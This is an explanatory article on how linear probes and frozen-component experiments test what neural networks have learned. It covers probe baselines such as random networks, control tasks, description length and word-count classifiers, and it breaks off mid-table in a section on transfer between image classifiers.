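# Linear probing and component freezing as tests of what a neural network has learned

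## What do probing and freezing each do?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by repeated correction on examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so researchers have to find out by experiment what a network has learned. In linear probing, they leave the network unchanged and train a very simple classifier on the values the network computes internally, to see whether some property of the input can be recovered from them. In component freezing, they hold one part of the network fixed while training the rest, then measure how well the whole network performs. Researchers use both methods to argue that a network, or one part of it, has or has not learned something.

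### Weights, training and held-out accuracy

*A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017), a tutorial for the PyTorch programming library, describes a neural network as a collection of nested functions. Most of these functions are layers. A layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, and outputs a new list. The multipliers in the sums are the network's weights. When the network processes an input, the list a layer outputs is the network's representation of that input at that layer. This list can conveniently be treated as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

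The running example comes from *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026), which describes networks trained to take the digits of a whole number n and output the digits of n/2 if n is even or 3n + 1 if n is odd. This is one step of the Collatz sequence from number theory. In base 8, the even number 170 is written 252, and the correct output is 125, which is 85 in base 10. The odd number 173 is written 255, and the correct output is 1010, or 520 in base 10. Because even and odd inputs need different treatment, we can ask whether such a network has learned to tell them apart.

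Whether a number is even is easy to learn from its base 8 digits. Every digit except the last counts multiples of 8, so the answer depends only on the last digit. It would be harder to learn in base 7, because the place values (1, 7, 49 and so on) are all odd. A number is then even exactly when the sum of its digits is even, so every digit matters.

Training starts from random weights. The computer runs an example through the layers (the forward pass) and compares the output with the correct answer. The size of the error is the loss, L. It then works backwards through the layers to find, for each weight w, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. This rate is the gradient, ∂L/∂w, and the computer moves each weight a small step against it:

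w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this for thousands of steps or more.

A network with enough weights can get every training example right by memorising the answers. Researchers therefore keep some examples out of training and measure accuracy on those, which is called held-out accuracy. Gomezjurado Gonzalez, for instance, held out 5,000 integers and counted an answer as correct only if every output digit matched. Researchers also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so that they can later test the network as it was at those steps.

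In grokking, a network begins to generalise to new inputs long after it has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*, a study of small networks trained to fill in tables of arithmetic and other operations.

### Five ways to train a network cut in two

Held-out accuracy is a score for a whole network. If the number-reading network gets every held-out number right, its computation must differ somewhere between even and odd inputs, but the score gives no hint of where. Questions about where call for cutting the network into parts. The simplest cut makes two:

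y = D(E(x))

The encoder E turns the input x into a representation h = E(x), and the decoder D turns h into the output y. The names come from machine translation. Dive into Deep Learning's *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* describes the 2014 design, in which one network processes the source sentence and passes a single vector to a second network, which produces the target sentence. The number-reading network is a transformer, a later design whose encoder produces one vector for each digit and whose decoder also takes in the output digits produced so far. The notation leaves out both details. It also applies to networks that weren't designed as an encoder and a decoder, because any stack of layers can be split at any point into an E followed by a D. When D is only a final linear layer, it is called a readout.

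To freeze a component is to skip the weight update for it. The component still computes: inputs pass forward through it as before. Gradients pass back through it as well, which is less obvious. By the chain rule, the gradient for the encoder's weights θ_E is

∂L/∂θ_E = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂h · ∂h/∂θ_E

The middle factor depends on the decoder's current weights, but the formula holds even if those weights never change. In a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Memory usage during backpropagation*, someone makes the same point to a user who feared that freezing the last layer would break the chain. A researcher can therefore freeze the end of a network and train the beginning, or freeze a component in the middle and train the parts on both sides of it.

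The discussion below uses five set-ups. In the table, a star marks weights frozen after earlier training, and a zero marks random weights that were never trained.

| Set-up | Function | Trained | Fixed | Usual target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | D(E(x)) | E and D, from random weights | nothing | the task |
| Linear probe | W·E\*(x) + b | W and b | E\* | a label the experimenter chose |
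| Fresh decoder on a frozen trained encoder | D′(E\*(x)) | D′, from random weights | E\* | the task |
| Training around a frozen random component | D(E₀(x)) | D, from random weights | E₀ | the task |
| Fine-tuning with some layers frozen | D(E₂(E₁\*(x))) | E₂ and D, from trained weights | E₁\* | a new task or new data |

**Linear probe.** Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, took the representation at each layer of an image classifier and fitted to it a classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b), where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. They blocked the gradient from flowing back out of the probe, so that fitting it could not alter the network, and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. For evenness the probe is simpler still. It computes one weighted sum,

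s = w·h + b

and predicts "even" if s is positive and "odd" otherwise. The experimenter supplies the labels, fits w and b on some numbers and scores the result on others, where guessing would be right half the time. Fitting is straightforward because the problem is convex: the training procedure cannot get stuck in a solution that is merely better than its neighbours.

A probe's labels can be unrelated to the network's own task. Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a network trained to judge the sentiment of a text and a probe trained to identify parts of speech. The network is trained first, and then only supplies representations for training the probe. Likewise, the encoder in the number-reading network never received the labels "even" and "odd", only digits and, through the gradient, corrections to the output digits.

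A probe is a freezing experiment in which everything is frozen except one small new layer. *Transfer learning & fine-tuning* (fchollet, 2020), a guide to the Keras programming library, describes two ways to reuse a trained network. One is to freeze it and train new layers on top, and the other is to run the data through it once, record the outputs, and train a small model on them. Probing studies often use the second method, but the two are equivalent if the inputs stay the same. PyTorch's tutorial freezes every weight of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and replaces its last linear layer with a new one that maps 512 values to 10 labels. An interpretability researcher would call this a linear probe, although the tutorial
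 classifies it as fine-tuning. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), the experimenters "freeze each trained encoder and fit a linear probe" on a related task, such as subtraction for a network trained on addition.

In a **fresh decoder** test, the researcher freezes the trained encoder, discards the decoder trained with it, and trains a new one from random weights, usually on the original task. Gomezjurado Gonzalez did this with the number-reading network and compared the result with a fresh decoder on a frozen random encoder and with a whole network trained from scratch. She froze the encoder's layers and also the tables that turn each digit and each position into a vector, because otherwise part of the input processing would have kept changing.

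**Frozen random component.** The researcher picks a component before training begins, leaves it at its random starting weights, and trains everything else. In the example, the frozen encoder turns digits into vectors, and the decoder has to produce the right output digits from those vectors. The frozen component could also be the attention weights (the part of a transformer that moves information between positions) or the readout. Because the other components train with the frozen one from the start, they can adjust to whatever it computes. The experiment therefore gives evidence about whether the task can be learned without training that component, not about what the component would have learned if trained.

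In **fine-tuning with some layers frozen**, all the old layers start from trained weights, and some of them continue to train. For example, a researcher might take the trained number-reading network, freeze the first few encoder layers, and continue training the rest on a variant rule that sends odd n to 5n + 1. If the researcher has also added new layers with random weights, the Keras guide advises training these to convergence while all the old layers are frozen, and only then unfreezing old layers and training them at a very low learning rate. Otherwise, the large early gradients from the random layers would wreck the trained weights.

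Freezing a component's weights does not always fix its behaviour, because some layers also hold values that change without any gradient. For example, batch normalisation rescales a layer's values using their running mean and variance, and it updates those two statistics during the forward pass. In Keras, marking a batch normalisation layer as untrainable stops these updates too, but the Keras guide describes this as a special case, and unfreezing the layer can restart them.

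A probe differs from the other freezing experiments in how much the researcher trains, on what target, and when. The number-reading network's representations have 256 values per position, and an evenness probe that uses their average over positions has 257 numbers to fit. The decoder has six layers, and its published dimensions imply about six million weights. A new decoder can therefore do much computation that the encoder never did, whereas the probe can only take a weighted sum of the averaged values and compare it with a threshold.

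A probe usually predicts one property that interests the experimenter, while the other set-ups usually keep to a full task. The distinction isn't sharp, since Alain and Bengio's own probes predicted the same image classes as the network they studied. Researchers train a probe or a fresh decoder after the network has been trained, though they can also fit a probe to every checkpoint to follow a property through a run. A frozen random component has to be in place from the first step, so the resulting network differs from the one ordinary training would have produced.

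### Three senses of "has learned"

When a probe performs well, Belinkov writes, the usual inference is that "the model has learned information relevant for the property." He also complains that studies switch between words such as quality, readability, extractability and usability without defining them. This matters because a network can fit one of these descriptions but not another.

Containing information about a property is not enough to count as learning it. If a network computes h from x alone, h cannot hold more information about any property z of the input than x does. This is the data processing inequality, I(h; z) ≤ I(x; z), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In base 8, the last input digit already determines whether the number is even, so no encoder, however well trained, can add information about evenness.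 It can, however, change the form in which that information appears. Alain and Bengio illustrate why form matters by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of the picture file's raw bytes. The printout holds more information, but it is useless to someone who needs to know at once whether there is a lion.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort how neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists talk about representation into three levels: a state carries information, the information is usable, or the system actually uses it. They place linear decoding at the level of usability, because choosing a linear classifier already assumes something about what a later stage could use. For probing and freezing, it helps to drop the first level and split usability in two, which leaves three senses.

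Evenness is **decodable** from the representation if a probe trained on some numbers predicts it better than chance on others. Decodability therefore depends on the probe as well as the representation, and *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines it relative to a representation, a family of permitted readouts and a tolerance. To see why the family matters, suppose a representation of two-digit numbers in base 7 records only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0). The number is even at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and odd at (0, 1) and (1, 0). No straight line separates the first pair from the second, so no linear probe can classify all the numbers correctly, but a classifier with one non-linear layer can.

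Decodability is also a weak standard. If the test set is large enough, a probe that is correct on 60 per cent of held-out numbers meets it, and a probe on an untrained network may meet it too. A probe's score therefore needs to be compared with baselines.

**Reusable with little data.** In this sense, the encoder has learned evenness if a new learner, given h instead of the digits, needs only a few examples to tell even from odd, or to do something that depends on the difference. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposes judging representations this way. One of its measures, ε sample complexity, is in essence the number of examples a learner needs before its loss on the task falls to a chosen level ε. Two representations might both let a learner sort even from odd perfectly after 50,000 labelled numbers, while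 only one does so after 50. A probe trained once, on plenty of data, would score them the same. A fresh decoder trained on a small set of examples tests this sense directly, and so does a probe if the experimenter varies the number of labels. The result still depends on the choice of ε and on the learner, since a method that learns slowly from one representation may do well with another.

**Used by the finished network.** The strongest sense concerns the original decoder: does it draw on evenness, as h carries it, to produce the output digits? Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate the total information that can be decoded from a state from the part that later computation actually takes up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for explaining networks from their internal workings, likewise warns that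 later layers may never use a property that a probe has found. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* makes use a property of the whole classifier f, and states the condition in terms of an intervention. Set the property M first to one value and then to another, and compare the outputs. If

P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) = P(f(O) | do(M = m₂))

for every pair of values, where O is the input and "do" means that the experimenter imposes the value, then f does not use M, however well a readout recovers it.

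A probe can read a property perfectly from a part of the internal state that the network doesn't use. Suppose the encoder stores whether n is even at two separate places in h, and the decoder's weights on the second copy are all zero. A probe fitted to the second copy alone is right every time, but overwriting that copy with its opposite changes none of the output digits. The network does use evenness, which it needs to choose between n/2 and 3n + 1, but it takes it from the first copy. A claim about use therefore has to name the place as well as the property. Testing that claim means interfering with that place in the trained network, for instance by ablation, where a researcher removes or overwrites part of the internal state and watches the output.

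## What does a high probe score show?

A high probe score shows that a property can be decoded from a representation. The score alone often doesn't support the conclusion researchers usually want, that training taught the network something about the property, because linear probes can also score well on untrained networks. Much of the work on probing since 2018 has gone into finding the right baseline for these scores.

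### Fitting and scoring a probe

To build a probe, a researcher first chooses a property and labels a set of inputs with it. The labels can come from a rule, as with evenness, or from human annotators, as with parts of speech. The researcher then runs the inputs through the frozen network and saves the representation at one layer. This saves time because fitting the probe takes many passes over the data. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through the image classifier ResNet-50, but could read 6,000 saved representations a second from a hard drive.

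Next, the researcher sets some inputs aside for testing. A random split isn't always enough, since near-copies of a training input may land in the test set. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), for example, the experimenters injected one of nine sentences into a language model's internal state and fitted a probe to identify which one. In one experiment, they kept all trials built on the same passage on the same side of the split, so the probe could not score well by recognising the passage.

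The usual probe is a logistic regression, which computes a score w_k·h + b_k for each class k and applies softmax:

p(k | h) = exp(w_k·h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·h + b_j)

Fitting the probe means finding the weights that minimise

J = −Σ_i log p(y_i | h_i) + λ Σ_k ‖w_k‖²

where y_i is the correct label of training example i. The sum over examples is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe gives the correct labels low probabilities. The other sum is L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and the researcher sets its strength λ. It matters most when a representation has more values than there are training examples. A linear classifier can then usually fit any labels at all, even random ones, and without the penalty the loss would keep falling as the weights grew towards infinity.

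J is convex in w and b because the network is frozen. For one example, the loss −log p(y | h) equals log Σ_j exp(s_j) − s_y, where s_j is the score of class j. This loss is convex in the scores, and the scores are linear in w and b because h doesn't change, so the loss is also convex in w and b. Adding up the losses and the penalty, which is convex too, gives another convex function. Two researchers with the same data and the same λ should therefore get the same predictions. The argument doesn't hold for a probe with a hidden layer, which is one reason Alain and Bengio held off from multi-layer probes.

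Finally, the researcher scores the probe on the test inputs. Plain accuracy can overstate a probe's performance when one class is common. If 90 per cent of inputs are negative, a classifier that always predicts "negative" scores 0.90. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the proportion correct among positives and the proportion correct among negatives. The same classifier would score 0.50 on this measure.

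### How separability changes with depth

The name "probe" and the practice of fitting one at every layer come from Alain and Bengio's 2016 paper, although Belinkov traces similar classifiers, fitted to word vectors, back to 2015. Alain and Bengio probed a trained ResNet-50 for an image's class, out of 1,000 possible classes. The probe's error was 0.94 after the first of the network's sixteen blocks of layers, 0.76 after the seventh, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the last, and it rose only once, by 0.01. The classes became steadily easier to separate with a linear classifier, even though the training loss is computed only from the network's output.

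Part of this fall in error may come from the greater number of values that the later probes received. To keep the probes small, the experimenters averaged each channel over the image, which left 256 values in the earliest blocks and 2,048 in the last ones. A linear classifier can separate classes better when it has more values to use. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six consecutive blocks that all had 1,024 channels, so the number of values can't explain the whole fall.

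Probes also helped find faults. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately bad network of 128 layers, with a shortcut connection that let the signal bypass the first half. The network trained, but probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal, which the loss alone would not have shown.

In the same paper, Alain and Bengio fitted probes to the random layers of a small network before training it on images of handwritten digits. Probe error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent as the images passed through the layers, so a probe could reach 98 per cent accuracy on a network that had learned nothing. Most of the gain came at the first non-linear step. The network computes many arbitrary weighted sums of the input, and this step replaces the negative ones with zero. A linear classifier on the results can draw boundaries that would be curved or jagged in the original input, so it can do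 better than a linear classifier on the input itself.

### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pushed the warning further. They took seriously the common description of probing as finding out how much information a representation R holds about a property T. The natural measure is mutual information:

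I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, before R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but any probe's average loss on new data is, in expectation, an overestimate of it. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe available, whether or not it is linear.

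There is also little left to find out. The network in question was BERT, a transformer that turns a sentence S into one vector for each piece of a word. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, it is possible in principle to recover the sentence from them. Since processing can never add information, it follows that

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first and last terms in the chain of inequalities are equal, so the terms between them must be equal too. This means that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

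This proof does not depend on training. Suppose we write the digits of a number as a vector and multiply it by a square matrix of random numbers. The matrix almost certainly has an inverse, so the product still determines whether the number is even. An untrained network that maps different inputs to different representations also preserves this information. Training therefore cannot be what makes the information present.

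Pimentel and colleagues went on to measure how much BERT adds to a simpler representation. They defined the gain over a control function c, which strips something out of the representation:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

Their c kept only the word and discarded the rest of the sentence. They then represented the word with fastText, a table with one fixed vector per word. For English parts of speech, the uncertainty was 3.61 bits initially, 0.39 bits given fastText and 0.23 bits given BERT, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. On the grammatical relations between pairs of words, which depend more on context, it did better in all eleven, but by at most 12 per cent.

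In several languages the estimated gain was negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. BERT's vectors identify the word, so a perfect probe could always look up the fastText vector and do at least as well. The actual probes could not learn to do this from the data they had. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that what matters is how easily a probe can extract the property, and that the field needed a proper definition of ease.

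This reply seems right. Shannon's measures assume that the true probability distribution is known, so they imply that neither data nor processing can ever help, as *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out. Neither a linear probe with a few thousand examples nor the next layer of a network has access to that distribution. V-information, a definition that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2019, reflects this. It replaces each uncertainty in the formula with the lowest average loss that any predictor in a chosen family V can reach. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes later work that used V-information to measure what a representation adds beyond a baseline.

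When V is the set of linear predictors, processing can create usable information. For example, whether a number written in base 7 is even depends on every digit. A logistic regression on the raw digits of a long number does little better than guessing, since no digit reveals much on its own. If an encoder adds up the digits and outputs whether the sum is even, a linear probe needs only that one value. The encoder has added no Shannon information, but it has made evenness easy for a linear probe to extract. Ease of extraction depends on the family of probes and the amount of data, however. Random layers can also increase it, as the handwritten digits showed, so a claim about training still needs a comparison with random layers.

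### Untrained networks as a baseline

The most direct comparison is the random-network baseline. The researcher fits the same kind of probe to a network of the same design with random weights, and subtracts:

gain from training = accuracy(trained network) − accuracy(random network)

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared probes on trained and untrained LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language processing before transformers. They trained classifiers with one hidden layer to predict each word's part of speech. The classifier reached 96.9 per cent accuracy on their best network, which was trained on 63 million sentences, and 93.8 per cent on an untrained network. Giving each word its most common tag, without using a network, scored 89.9 per cent.

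Zhang and Bowman then trained the classifier on only 1 per cent of the labelled sentences. The trained network's score was almost unchanged at 94.8 per cent, while the untrained network's fell to 74.5 per cent, below the 81.8 per cent achieved by giving each word its most common tag. The trained network's lead had grown from about 3 points to about 20, although neither network had changed.

Their explanation was that the classifiers had memorised word combinations. An untrained network scrambles the words of a sentence but keeps them distinguishable, so a classifier with many examples can learn which combinations go with which tags. To check this, they trained classifiers to identify a word's neighbours from its representation. These classifiers did better with representations from untrained networks than with those from any trained network. Training had made neighbouring words harder to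 identify and grammatical categories easier, which is strong evidence that the trained networks' tagging scores did not depend only on memorised word combinations.

### Control tasks

Memorisation can inflate a probe's score on a trained network too. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring it with a task that has no linguistic content. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave the word that tag wherever it appeared. "Dog" might always count as a verb and "the" as a number. A probe can get this right on new sentences only by recognising each word and remembering its arbitrary tag. They defined

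selectivity = accuracy(real task) − accuracy(control task)

One study probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers, and a version of it that kept the trained input word vectors but had random LSTM weights.

| Representation | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
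| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained LSTM | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. The linear probes could also memorise a lot. The probe on ELMo's second layer scored only 0.3 points higher on the real task than the probe on the untrained LSTM, but it scored 10.5 points lower on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang inferred that it relied less on word identity and more on something the layer had learned about grammar.

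Pimentel and colleagues questioned the design of control tasks. They pointed out that the ideal solution to one is a lookup table, and asked why a good probe should be bad at memorising when word learning is itself largely memory. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenged Hewitt and Liang's assumption that only the probe could be responsible for success on random tags. It found that control-task accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so the representation must contribute as well. The table above also suggests this, since the same linear probe scored between 65.2 and 75.7 on random tags depending on the representation.

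*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) showed that selectivity and information gain have the same error apart from irrelevant terms, and found that they largely agree in practice. The choice between them therefore matters less than the argument over them suggests. Selectivity remains a standard control, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still teaches it in 2026. The main limit of selectivity, as Belinkov notes, is that it suits properties of single words, because words recur in new sentences. Whole sentences rarely recur, so a probe has nothing to memorise and reuse.

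Many recent studies instead shuffle the training labels at random across examples. Even an expressive probe learns nothing from shuffled labels that carries over to new inputs, so its test score should fall to chance. A higher score would suggest a mistake in the experiment, such as training examples leaking into the test set. A score at chance doesn't rule out the kind of memorisation that Hewitt and Liang measured.

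### Description length

Zhang and Bowman had reduced the probe's training data to separate trained from random networks, and Hewitt and Liang had reduced the size of the probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that accounts for both the amount of data and the size of the probe. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. The message is therefore short when the representation makes the labels easy to predict.

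In the online version, Alice sends a first small block of labels with no probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and p_i is the probability that the probe trained on blocks 1 to i gives to the labels in the next one. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well pays for its early mistakes. The measure is thus close to an area under the learning curve, and to the sense of "learned" in which a representation is reusable with little data.

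The variational version charges for the probe itself:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ_i log₂ p(y_i | h_i)]

Here α is a distribution over probe weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after fitting. The KL divergence between them is the number of bits needed to describe the fitted probe. A complicated probe may predict every label and still produce a long message.

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5 per cent on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9 per cent on Hewitt and Liang's random ones. The description length, measured with the online code, was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the input word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent, against 93.7 for the real ones), but their description length was still longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. Across ten probe designs on these vectors,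 accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but their description length was never shorter.

Voita and Titov also compared trained ELMo with a version whose layers above the word vectors were random matrices. On another set of part-of-speech data, accuracy at the first layer was 97.8 per cent for the trained network and 95.7 per cent for the random one. Accuracy differed by only about 2 points, but the online code was about 50 per cent longer for the random network (294 kilobits, compared with 192). Researchers still use description length, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). But a code length means little by itself, so description length refines the comparison with a random network and does not replace it.

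In *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) probed representations without fitting. They chose random directions in the representation space, kept them fixed while the network trained, and measured how strongly the values along them tracked each example's difficulty. This relation strengthened during training when the task was estimating surface orientation or filling in missing parts of images, but stayed near its initial level in image classification. It did not always change together with the scores of fitted linear probes, so some of the change in a fitted probe's score during training may come from refitting the probe.

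### Probing networks that have learned nothing

The same problem appears in later experiments on transformers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study, in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner and, using standard statistics, found brain regions that appeared to respond to emotion. The paper reports a similar result for language models, in which a simple probe on a BERT with random weights predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive.

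The proposed remedy is a significance test in which random networks take the place of chance. The researcher computes a score T for the trained network, then creates B random versions of it and repeats the whole analysis on each. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least T) / (B + 1)

With B = 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. That is low enough to test one layer at the usual 0.05 threshold. But if a researcher tests all twelve layers of BERT and divides the threshold by twelve, they need at least 239 random networks.

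The experimenters applied the test to three properties. For **sentiment**, they averaged BERT's vectors over each of 1,000 film reviews and fitted a linear probe at every layer. Probes on all layers of the trained network beat guessing with large effect sizes. None differed significantly from probes on 100 random networks, although the effect size relative to those networks rose in the later layers. An average of random word vectors is roughly a compressed count of the words in a review, and words such as "awful" are strong clues to sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since a test on 1,000 reviews can miss a modest difference.

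The **part-of-speech** test used 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers remained significantly better than the random networks. Effect sizes were also much smaller against the random networks than against a baseline that always chose the most common tag. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack the information. Much of it is already linearly available in the input word vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

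The third experiment followed a 2024 study by Gurnee and Tegmark of whether language models have a map of the world. That study covered **space and time**, but the experiment tested only space. It used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and fitted linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. The random versions kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The measure was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts.

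The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. After all the random layers, R² was still about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations. That figure is the difference divided by the spread among random networks, so even a small improvement produces a large number if those networks score nearly alike. Pythia's layers did learn something about geography, but most of what a probe finds in them was already in the word vectors.

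### Comparing with the raw input

The geography result shows why a random network is not the only baseline worth having. A raw-input baseline shows how much of a score needs no network at all. For text, the usual version is TF-IDF, which *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) explains as a list with one number per word in the vocabulary: how often the word occurs in the text, weighted down if it is common everywhere. The baseline is a logistic regression fitted to these lists, so it differs from the probe only in what it receives as input. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model's internals only if it beats both the commonest class and a text classifier of this kind, and reports

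added points = best probe accuracy − strongest baseline accuracy

"Best" here means the best layer. If a researcher picks that layer by its test score, the score will be a little too high because it is the highest of many noisy scores, so the researcher should choose the layer using separate data.

Word counts alone can score far above chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions into six levels of difficulty, and TF-IDF, a method based on word counts, reached 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for ten emotions scored 63.6 per cent, compared with 54.6 for TF-IDF, 10.6 with shuffled labels and 10 for chance. The probe was therefore 53.6 points above chance but only 9 points above TF-IDF.

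Some probes score much higher than classifiers given only the text. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a sentiment classifier ranked a random positive text above a random negative one 97 per cent of the time when it used a language model's internal values, and 83 per cent when it used TF-IDF, which cannot recognise "not bad" as praise. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes on 220 queries worded to mislead about the abilities needed to answer them. The probes identified the right category 79 per cent of the time, against about 62 per cent for three text-only classifiers. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes for the type of reasoning step beat text classifiers overall, but the text classifier did slightly better on one type, breaking a problem into parts, which comes with stock phrases.

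How much a high probe score shows depends on the property being probed. One example is whether a number is even. In base 8, a logistic regression given the last digit is always right, so no probe on any encoder can beat the raw-input baseline. In base 7, the same baseline performs close to chance, so a high probe score would mean that the encoder had combined the digits. Showing that training was responsible would still require a random-network baseline.

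### A worked example

Suppose a researcher probes a language model for whether film reviews are positive and gets a score of 0.95. The test set has 2,000 reviews, 60 per cent of them positive. The researcher has fitted every classifier twice, once with 20,000 labelled reviews and once with 200. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Classifier | Accuracy, 20,000 labels | Accuracy, 200 labels |
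|---|---|---|
| Always "positive" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Probe on random networks (mean of 20) | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Probe on the trained network | 0.95 | 0.90 |

With 20,000 labels, the probe's accuracy is 0.35 higher than always guessing "positive", 0.06 higher than word counts and 0.03 higher than the average random network. The average random network therefore achieves more than nine tenths of the probe's improvement over guessing, without any training. If chance variation in accuracy is about 0.011 for guessing on 2,000 reviews, and the random networks' scores have a standard deviation of 0.005, the effect size is 32 relative to guessing but only 6 relative to the random networks. If no random network reached 0.95, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, the lowest possible with 20 random networks.

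A gain of 0.03 is small, but it cuts the errors from 160 to 100. The 200-label column gives better evidence of learning, because there the trained network beats word counts, the strongest baseline in that column, by 0.16. The researcher can fairly conclude that training made sentiment much easier to extract from few examples, though a probe trained on enough labels could find most of it in a random network. The baselines in the table can't show whether the model uses that sentiment when it produces text.

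## What does freezing a trained component show?

If a new decoder learns faster or from fewer examples on a frozen trained encoder than on a frozen random one, the trained encoder holds something useful for the task. The lack of such an improvement is much weaker evidence that the encoder holds nothing useful, because a decoder can learn badly on a frozen encoder for reasons unrelated to what the encoder has learned.

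### Why the test needs two comparisons

A fresh decoder for the number-reading network has six million weights, so it might learn the Collatz step even with an untrained encoder. High accuracy by itself would therefore be weak evidence about the trained encoder. Training the same decoder on a frozen random encoder shows how much of the accuracy comes from the decoder and the network's design.

However, a random encoder can be too easy to beat. Its layers may scramble the digits so badly that the decoder spends most of its training learning to unscramble them. An encoder that passed the digits through unchanged would then do better, even though it computed nothing about evenness.

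A network trained from scratch doesn't have this handicap, since its encoder can change. Suppose such a network needs 20,000 steps to reach 90 per cent held-out accuracy, and a fresh decoder on the frozen trained encoder needs 2,000. The trained encoder probably computes something that the other network had to learn. If the fresh decoder needs 30,000 steps, it may still do better than a decoder on the random encoder, but perhaps only because the trained encoder hinders it less. Training from scratch also changes more weights, so the best learning rate may differ, and the researcher should tune it for each network.

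### Copying layers between image classifiers

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues ran the classic version of this experiment on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They split the classes at random into two halves, A and B, each with about 645,000 photographs, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then, for each n from 1 to 7, they copied the first n layers of one network, froze them, added new, randomly initialized layers on top, and trained the new layers on half B.

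Copying layers from the network trained on A tests how well they work on a new task. Copying from the network trained on B is a control, because the frozen layers were already trained on the task the new layers have to learn. The experimenters also repeated both versions without freezing the copied layers. The network trained on B in the ordinary way classified 62.5 per cent of test images correctly, and this is the baseline for the other networks in the table.

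| Copied layers | Frozen | Free to train |
|---|---|---|
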